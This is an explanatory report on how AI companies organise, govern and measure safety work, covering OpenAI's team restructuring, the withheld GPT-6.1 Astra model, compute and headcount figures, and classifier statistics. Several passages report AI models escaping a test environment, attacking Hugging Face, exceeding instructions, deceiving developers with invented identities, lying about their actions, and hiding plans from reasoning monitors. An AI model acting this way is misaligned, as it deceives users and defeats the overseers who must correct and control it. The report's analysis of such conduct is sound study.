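In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) was among the first articles to relay the story. OpenAI denied disbanding the team in responses to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and to ETV Bharat, in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

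| | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| Who does the work? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject, such as biology and cybersecurity | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
| Who oversees it? | No dedicated central team | Saachi Jain, the head of safety |

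Neither account suggests that OpenAI stopped assessing catastrophic risks. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian account of the Financial Times report, adds that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, was staying at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI. Scandinaro had joined from Anthropic only in February.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. In April 2025, 16 months before the dispute, OpenAI had already described Preparedness work as spread over several teams. If the staff returned to that arrangement after a few months under a dedicated head, it would be reasonable to say either that the team had been disbanded or that it still existed.

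It matters more whether anyone looks at all the risks together. Constantin argues that no single team now does. One group might find that a model is fairly good at breaking into computer systems, while another finds that it is fairly good at planning laboratory work. Each result might fall below its own threshold, but a person who saw both might worry that the model could steal restricted research and then help someone use it. Jain or a member of the Safety Advisory Group could be that person. But Jain also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety systems, whereas the head of Preparedness had only catastrophic risk to think about.

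Constantin also stresses that the reported change came weeks after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The timing is ambiguous, because a company might reorganise its risk assessors after such a failure in order to do better. The Financial Times linked the change to streamlining ahead of OpenAI's expected stock market listing, which would be less reassuring, and has not withdrawn its report.

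### Arguments for and against the changes

Besides the need for speed, defenders of these mergers argue that a separate safety team can become isolated from the people it needs to influence. In 2024 several unnamed AI safety experts told The Information that keeping Superalignment apart from the rest of research might have been a mistake, because it could create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. This is a good argument for moving alignment researchers closer to the people who train models, who may otherwise never use their methods. But the experts were discussing a research team, and the argument is weaker for testers and risk assessors, who are supposed to challenge the developers and may need some distance from them.

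In the best-known criticism, Leike wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led one of the company's main safety teams, so he was in a good position to judge, though people who resign over a disagreement tell their own side of it. He was describing a period when that team, Superalignment, was still separate and had a well-known co-founder as joint leader and a public promise of resources. His criticism is strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities as he saw them, but it doesn't show that keeping Superalignment separate would have changed them.

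The Next Web reports that critics of the 2026 merger think a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety. If a test result could delay or block a model that her researchers have spent months on, she has to resolve the conflict herself, whereas two separate executives would have taken it to someone more senior. To follow the EU's code of practice, OpenAI would probably have to have someone other than Glaese monitor severe risks.

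In 2024, The Information also raised the concern that the new structure gave Altman more direct power. By July 2026 he had handed the safety teams to others, but they were still not independent of the research organisation.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The strongest formal check on OpenAI's managers is the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors. When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, it could only advise the board. Its members were Altman and three other directors, who together made up half of the board, according to The Information. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

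The committee has since gained much more power and now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025, the committee can require extra protections or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. None of OpenAI's safety teams is publicly known to have such a veto.

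The committee is also further from commercial pressure than Glaese or Jain, but its members still face some. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the charity and the company. The charity owns a large stake in the company, so a delay that lowered the company's value would cost the charity money.

In 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain protections were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped one.

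The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. He also advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. A director with his background may notice when managers choose a test that makes their results look good, which someone from finance or law could easily miss.

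### The model OpenAI held back in September 2026

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was not always honest with users about what it had done. Jain told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

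Jain said that a model must persist through some obstacles to be useful, but may bypass a restriction if it never gives up. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models, but it was too persistent.

No public account names the person or committee that made the decision. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome, but neither fact shows who made the final decision. If the Preparedness Framework applied, Altman or an appointee should have decided. It may not have applied, because the reported problems concerned obedience and honesty more than weapons or hacking. In that case, Glaese, Chen or Jain could have decided without a formal recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The board's committee could also have ordered the hold, though no report suggests that it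 did.

The hold gives some support to Chen's case for the merger. Less than three months after the merger, researchers' objections reached someone with the power to act, and OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He also considers the suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A company interested only in its next product would probably not have given up the launch.

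But the hold came in a week when caution was unusually easy. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Even a safety team with very little influence might have won the argument then. The hold would be better evidence for the new structure if it had come in a quieter month, or if OpenAI had said who could have overruled the researchers.

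In August, OpenAI had also paused some of the work on its previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, it found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

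The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a less favourable result in a study published on the same day that OpenAI confirmed the hold. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that, in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In some simulations, it invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. The two sets of tests also covered different situations, so both results could be correct. Still, the merged organisation approved a model that an outside tester soon found worse in an important respect, and less than four weeks later refused to release the next one. This record is too short and too mixed to show whether the merger helped.

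### Changes from October to December 2026

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October. He explained in The Atlantic that he considered the company's culture broken. Later that month Madry, who had left OpenAI in May, announced that he was returning. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety now had to become a central priority.

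Madry will work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on how the pace of AI progress should affect OpenAI's strategy. His old team assessed particular models, but his new job sounds more like advising on the company's overall direction. Neither he nor Altman said that he would run Preparedness again or have any authority over releases.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

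Apollo's team can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but it can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The newsletter welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors change what outsiders may learn about OpenAI's models, but the agreements as described give them no power to stop a release.

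### What departures and closed teams can show

Robinson left and Madry returned within a few weeks of each other, so a net count of arrivals and departures would show little change. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. But Axios reports that Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left around the same time. One Axios source called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. According to ETV Bharat, some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

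Outsiders can't tell whether safety leaders left OpenAI unusually often, because the company doesn't publish how many managers it has, or how many leave, in safety or other teams. Four departures among 20 safety managers would be the same 20% rate as 30 among 150 other managers. A resignation is more informative when the person describes a specific event, such as a test that managers cut short, because journalists or regulators can then look for evidence of it.

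The closure of a team is just as hard to interpret. Suppose Larkfield dissolves its group of three risk assessors and moves each of them to a different team. If they still spend five days a week running the same tests, the change does not make its products less safe. If each new manager takes one of those days for other work, Larkfield loses three of its 15 person-days of risk assessment a week. It could lose the same three days without dissolving the group, and newspapers would be unlikely to report that.

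Products can also become safer in one way and less safe in another, regardless of how the teams are organised. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but is also less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the merger, so much of the work behind both results was probably done under the old reporting lines.

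## The metrics used to judge safety work

Team names and resignations reveal little about how well safety engineers work, so companies and outsiders also rely on numbers, which measure very different things. Staff counts, for example, measure what a company puts into safety, and incident counts imperfectly measure what went wrong. Any of these numbers can improve while the products stay as dangerous as before, as the following invented cases from Larkfield illustrate.

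| What the metric observes | Example | How the number could improve without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Resources: staff, money and computing power | 30 safety engineers | Larkfield starts counting its security staff as safety staff |
| Activity: work completed | 400 flags closed in a week | Reviewers close difficult flags after a quick glance |
| Coverage: the share of products, traffic, tests or training runs that a safeguard or review reaches | A classifier on 100% of products | Managers leave internal tools off the list of products |
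| Safeguard performance: accuracy, delay and computing overhead | A classifier that catches 95% of test attacks | Engineers test it only on old attacks |
| Model behaviour in tests: harmful answers and needless refusals | Harmful answers to 1% of test prompts | Trainers teach the model to refuse anything that resembles the test |
| Response time: how long discovery, containment or repair takes | Repairs within two days | Responders start the clock when they open a ticket |
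| Harm in use: incidents and the share of use that is harmful | Three incidents in a year | The monitoring team looks at fewer conversations |

### Computing power and the 20% promise

The best-known resource measure in AI safety dates from July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to this.

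The team had about 25 members when it closed. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget each quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike complained publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of the sources said access got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Another said the problems had existed from the start.

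One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units. The team lasted about ten months. If the promise meant 20 units every year, OpenAI should have delivered about 17 by then. If it meant 5 units a year for four years, OpenAI should have delivered about 4. If it meant 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the 20 in the fourth year, OpenAI could have delivered 1 unit and still claimed to be on schedule.

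The promise also referred to a fixed amount, though many people probably took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's total, however large that became. If the total later grew to 500 units, the promised 20 would be only 4% of it.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%. That would fall well short of an even schedule but might satisfy the most back-loaded one. The refused requests are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because they show that the team had a use for more chips and that managers preferred to use them elsewhere.

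Anthropic has since begun to publish its own figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a company post from September 2026, includes the allocation of computing power as one of three measurements. In one sample week that July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12%. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, the company counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. If such mixed work made up 10% of the total, splitting it evenly between the two categories would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%.

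A percentage from one week is also a poor guide to spending. Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus gave no figure for safety research and called the returns on it unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that would be about $360 million, but the July week may have been unusual, and the $5.9 billion includes internal uses of Claude that may not count as AI research.

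Independent checks could make such figures more trustworthy. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland wants this mainly as a first step towards slowing AI development, but audited reports would also make it possible to check a promise like OpenAI's. The auditors would still need an agreed rule for classifying mixed work.

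### Safety headcounts

Published headcounts are hard to compare because companies include different kinds of work in them. OpenAI's 25 Superalignment researchers worked on one long-term problem, while the roughly 90 people on Google's responsibility team do several kinds of testing and research. Google DeepMind's alignment group could give only a range for its size in 2024.

Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety work in December 2026 also makes safety headcounts harder to compare, because that work includes security. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to such projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Some of these people will presumably protect the model's weights from theft. Another developer might do just as much security work but leave it out of its safety headcount because its security department has always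 handled it.

Larkfield could also give several honest counts of its safety staff. It has 30 safety engineers, but someone who regards safety training as ordinary model development would count 23. If the company also counted eight security engineers and its 12 champions, it could announce 50, even though the champions together do little more than one person's full-time work. Anyone comparing companies would need to state which tasks they include, how much of each person's time goes to those tasks, and whether they count temporary transfers.

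### Activity and coverage

Activity metrics count completed work, such as launches reviewed or flaws repaired. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the post announcing the December transfer that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is probably good, since attackers can no longer use those flaws. But the total combines trivial and serious flaws and does not show how many remain. It would also rise if the company wrote worse code or improved its search tools.

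Anthropic's figures for its internal AI agents are equally hard to interpret. In August 2026, the company's main internal platform screened more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. Some of those blocks may have prevented serious damage, while others may have interrupted harmless commands. If the rate fell to one in 100,000 the next month, the agents might be behaving better, or the monitor might be detecting less of their bad behaviour.

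A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. The 50 or so that reach staff are about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Staff might still read only 50 in a week when the agents behaved much worse, if they had no time for more.

Coverage metrics depend heavily on what a company includes in the total. On Anthropic's main platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time, a monitor checked every action before it ran. Yet Anthropic's August risk report indicated that only about half of the text its agents processed reached one of the main monitors. Both figures can be right, because the first counts actions on a single platform and the second counts text, but a board shown only the first would find it more reassuring.

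Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a broader coverage goal for January 2027, called "eyes on everything". The company wants central records of all its critical AI development activities, and AI systems that search those records for threats from staff, outsiders or the models. Whoever decides which activities are critical will largely determine whether Anthropic meets the goal.

### One classifier and several verdicts

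The main measures for a classifier are its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches), its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags), the delay it adds and the computing power it uses. If harmful cases are rare, a classifier can score well on the first two and still produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose Larkfield's chat app handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

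| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All conversations | about 10,095 | about 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct (95 of 10,095). Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real cases. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

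The engineers who built the classifier would probably call it a success because it catches 95% of harmful conversations and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitoring team would call it a failure because Larkfield has only five people to check the flags. At five minutes per flag, checking one day's flags would take about 840 hours, which would occupy 105 people on eight-hour shifts.

The product teams might disagree about whether this error rate is acceptable. If the classifier blocks whatever it flags, one harmless chat in a thousand fails, which the chat app's director may accept. A coding agent, however, may call the model 200 times during one task. If every call has the same error rate and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once (1 − 0.999^200). The risk assessors would want to know what the five missed conversations were about,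 because missing five spammers a day matters much less than missing five people who want a biological weapon.

Larkfield could send the flagged conversations to a second, more accurate model. Suppose that model correctly flags 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful and 100 harmless conversations would then reach the monitoring team each day, so nearly half the flags would be correct and two people could check them. Because the second model would process only about 0.1% of the traffic, it would add only about 10% to the computing bill for classification even if it cost 100 times as much per conversation as the first.

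The change lowers recall from 95% to about 90%. If Larkfield judged the classifier's builders on recall alone, they would have a reason to oppose the change, even though it makes the whole system far more useful.

### Test results, response times and harm in use

Developers also test the model by measuring how often it gives harmful answers and how often it refuses reasonable requests. They should report the two rates together, because a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. If a new version of Larkfield's model cuts harmful answers from 2% to 1% of dangerous test prompts but raises needless refusals from 3% to 9% of ordinary prompts, the safety trainers have met their goal, but the API team will soon get customer complaints.

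The result also depends on who writes the test. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own simulation and worse in the UK AI Security Institute's, so a manager could praise or criticise the training team depending on which result they cited.

Response times measure how quickly a company discovers, contains or repairs a problem, and they depend heavily on when the measurement starts. Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after Claude sent it, and a company that measured only the time from discovery to repair would leave out those 72 days. An average response time also omits incidents that nobody has found, so better detection can raise the average by uncovering old cases.

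Incident counts have a similar problem, because they can rise without the models becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's total of serious hacking-test incidents rose from three to four in August only because staff found an old one.

Prevalence is the estimated share of all use that is harmful, including harmful use the company did not catch. It is closer to what users and the public care about than most other metrics, but it is hard to estimate. Anthropic's prospectus has a loosely related figure. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers. Because the figure measures revenue, one such developer could count for more than thousands of small-time scammers,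 and many breaches may not harm anyone.

A company can estimate the number of harmful conversations by dividing the confirmed cases by its classifier's recall. Larkfield's 95 confirmed cases a day and 95% recall give an estimate of 100. But Larkfield has to estimate that recall from attacks its engineers already know about. If the classifier catches only half of the newer attacks that people now use, the true number is 190 a day, and Larkfield is missing 95 rather than the five it assumes. Engineers who overestimate their classifier's recall will therefore underestimate the harm, and random checks do little to correct this when harmful conversations are so rare.

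### Judging a system, a team and a person

How well a safeguard performs doesn't always reflect how well its team worked. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak and the recall of Larkfield's classifier drops from 95% to 80% overnight. The safeguards team may still have performed well if it noticed the drop within a day and had a fix ready within a week. One of its engineers may have performed even better by warning in writing two months earlier that this kind of attack would work. Recall could also rise because the research group supplied a better model to build the classifier on, in which case the safeguards team would deserve no credit.

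Anthropic's roadmap sets dated goals for areas such as security and safeguards instead of for named teams. In February 2026, Anthropic chose to test its automated red-teaming system by comparing it with its bug bounty, almost eight months before it completed the system. The system attacked three generations of classifiers with eight questions each. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This was a success for the people who built the system, but each jailbreak it found was also a weakness in a colleague's classifier. The published comparison doesn't include the share of attacks the classifiers stopped.

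Some of the goals measured activity. One required a report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards, and Anthropic counted it as complete once staff had sent the report to the company's leaders. Anthropic moved the deadline for another goal from May to September because it wanted the same people to work on more urgent security improvements. Judging those staff only by the original date would have penalised them for following the company's own priorities.

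The alignment goal was the hardest to score. As part of it, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. The existing reviews may have been very good, or both methods may have overlooked the same problems. In October, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment.

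Public documents contain less information about how companies judge individuals. Anthropic's *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards*, a job advertisement now closed, asks for someone to make safety tests reflect real use, check the accuracy of automated graders and find gaps in what the tests cover. Anthropic's *Product Manager, Safeguards* is for someone who will lead the development of metrics on performance and blind spots. Neither advertisement gives criteria for promotion, and both roles involve helping to create the numbers that others use to judge safety work.

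Safety metrics are a poor basis for judging the people who produce them. Suppose Larkfield's automated grader reports harmful answers to 1% of test prompts, and an engineer discovers that it misses half of them. Correcting for this doubles the reported rate to 2%, although the model hasn't changed and the engineer has done excellent work. Larkfield would do better to ask specialists from another team whether the engineer chose an important problem, investigated it carefully and told the right people.

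### The interpretability team's new priorities

A company also has to decide how long to wait for results. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to fully explain how models work internally. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the previous year to favouring research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

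One practical reason Lindsey gives is that staff increasingly need to explain why a model misbehaved, as they did after the hacking-test incidents, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that it may become harder to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, which makes it more urgent to have monitors that inspect the model's internal signals.

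Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and the company's wider alignment group now also emphasises production work more. Two of the best-known groups in the field have moved in the same direction, though either could have influenced the other.

A shorter horizon makes a team easier to judge. If researchers build a monitor from a model's internal signals, the company can test within months whether it catches misbehaviour that other monitors miss. A full explanation of how a large model works might take ten years, and for much of that time a manager could not tell progress from a dead end. But a team that must show results in 18 months may abandon work that would have succeeded in three years. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and how training affects their later behaviour,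 which should reduce that risk.

### How outsiders grade companies

Outsiders see few of these internal numbers, so they grade companies on broader evidence. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine developers. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their scores. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

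Most of the indicators do not measure the results of safety engineering. The table sorts them by what they examine. The third column gives all 37 indicators equal weight. The last column gives the six domains equal weight and divides each domain's weight equally among its indicators.

| What the indicators examine | Number | Share with equal indicators | Share with equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|
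| Results: four sets of benchmark tests and the record of major incidents | 5 | 14% | 9% |
| Technical practice: risk testing, protection of safeguards, watermarking, privacy, monitoring and safety research | 11 | 30% | 31% |
| Information sharing: published specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reports and policy positions | 10 | 27% | 17% |
| Governance, risk frameworks, long-term strategy, support for outside research and military use | 11 | 30% | 44% |

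A few indicators could go in a different row. Privacy, for instance, depends on company policy as well as engineering. The experts' actual weights may also have differed from both sets of shares. But on either calculation, measured results make up less than a sixth of the total, a smaller share than information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

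Disclosure also affects the other rows, because the experts can only credit work they know about. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, plus a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company could raise its grade by answering the questions and publishing a safety framework, without changing any of its classifiers. This is partly fair, because outsiders have good reason to distrust safety work they cannot see. But the index states that there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which could partly reflect the company's silence, although former employees have described something similar.

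The experts also judged whether companies were working on the right problems. They questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic take prevention as seriously as detection. These experts might therefore give Anthropic's interpretability team less credit for better monitoring than its own managers would. Benchmarks can't settle that disagreement because it is about which risks matter most.

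The index cannot reflect problems that a company has yet to discover or disclose. Evidence collection ended several weeks before Anthropic disclosed its hacking-test incidents. At least one of them had happened in January, but the experts who gave Anthropic the highest grade for current harms could not have known about it.

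## Why safety results are hard to measure

A company's managers have more data than outsiders for judging its safety engineers, but the most serious harms are also the rarest, and some of the engineers' best work produces nothing that can be counted.

### Rare failures and clean tests

Suppose Larkfield runs 100,000 test conversations and finds no harmful answers. If each conversation has the same chance *p* of producing one, and the conversations are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

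(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Larkfield's bound is therefore 3 in 100,000. With 10 million conversations a day, its clean test is compatible with up to 300 harmful answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, Larkfield would need 30 million tests without a harmful answer. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave surgeons the same warning when some were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

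The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that Larkfield recognises every failure. If its grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 600 a day. But the true number could be zero, and treating the upper bound as a forecast can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, recommends combining the clean result with whatever else is known. If Larkfield's last model failed about once in a million conversations, a similar new model probably won't be 30 times worse. This reasoning is weakest when the new model differs a lot from the old one, which is also when Larkfield most needs the test.

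Engineers can also learn more from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer when sent repeatedly. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a single trial, but it has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sent. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to produce harmful answers.

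The researchers converted each prompt's chance *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the worst prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score fell roughly in a straight line as the score rose. They fitted this line to the ten worst prompts in a small test and extended it to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are useful but imprecise, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value from 0.1% to 10%.

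A staged rollout, in which a company releases a model to a few users first, provides evidence from real use. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only in real use, however much a developer tests beforehand. Suppose Larkfield gives its new model 1% of its traffic for a day. That is another 100,000 conversations, so a day without failures leaves the same upper bound of 300 failures a day after the full launch. If the true rate is one in a million, Larkfield has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that day, even though the full launch would cause about ten a day. The first users may also be friendlier than later ones, especially if the company picks them. Staged rollouts are therefore better at limiting damage than at showing that a model is safe. At 1% of traffic, even the worst failure rate compatible with Larkfield's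 clean test would harm about three people a day.

### The same question in a product experiment

Product teams often measure a change by giving it to one random group of users and comparing that group with another. According to a common approximation in *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023), a test with a yes-or-no outcome needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² users in each group, where *p* is the average rate in the two groups and *d* is the difference the team wants to detect. The 16 comes from accepting a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real one.

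Suppose Larkfield's product team wants to know whether a new feature raises the share of users who come back the next month from 40% to 40.4%. Its safety team wants to know whether a new safeguard halves the rate of a serious harm that affects one user in 100,000.

| | Retention | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Change to detect | 40% to 40.4% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 |
| Relative size of the change | 1% | 50% |
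| Users needed in each group | about 240,000 | about 5 million |
| Expected cases in the two groups | about 96,000 and 97,000 | about 48 and 24 |

The safety team needs 20 times as many users to detect a change that is 50 times larger in relative terms. To detect a 1% fall in the harm, it would need about 16 billion users per group, roughly twice the world's population.

The product team can also count returning users from login records, while the safety team has to find about 70 harmed users among nearly 10 million and recognise the harm. If reviewers wrongly count one unharmed user in 100,000 as harmed, the number of users needed in each group rises to about 11 million. Some experiments would be indefensible at any size. Larkfield could compare two wordings of a warning, but it could hardly justify switching off its biological weapons filter for half its users.

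### Harms that never happen

A safety engineer who repairs a flawed practice task may prevent a cyberattack two years later without anyone knowing. Companies had trouble recognising preventive work long before AI. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied why most programmes to improve how companies work achieve so little. They concluded that the results depended on how a programme interacted with the company's physical, economic, social and psychological structures, and had little to do with the choice of technique. An engineer whose manager rewards only visible fixes has a reason to wait until a problem occurs instead of preventing it.

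Suppose a repair cuts Larkfield's chance of a major incident from 5% a year to 1%. Larkfield would probably have no major incident in a given year, with or without the repair. Telling the two rates apart would take about 290 years of records from companies with the repair and another 290 from companies without it, according to the formula for product experiments.

The best available remedy is to collect near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. An engineer might notice before a launch that a filter is switched off, or a monitor might block an agent that was about to delete a customer's files. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a team can see patterns in them.

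AI developers have an unusual advantage in measuring safety because they can rerun part of an event. In one incident during Anthropic's hacking tests, the model broke into an outside system, identified it as real and stopped. Anthropic then restarted the model many times from the point where it had stopped. It stopped again in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the original outcome, though reassuring at first, was probably lucky.

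Near-miss counts depend heavily on how willing people are to report. If Larkfield's count rises from 10 to 30, its products may be getting more dangerous, or its staff may have started to trust the reporting system. A manager who treats the higher number as a failure will soon get fewer reports. AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019) summarises an article in which the organisational theorist Karl Weick drew on air traffic control and NASA to recommend that organisations praise reliability internally. Praise would help engineers whose work prevents trouble, but managers would still have to judge which products have had little trouble because of good work.

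### Better detection and higher incident counts

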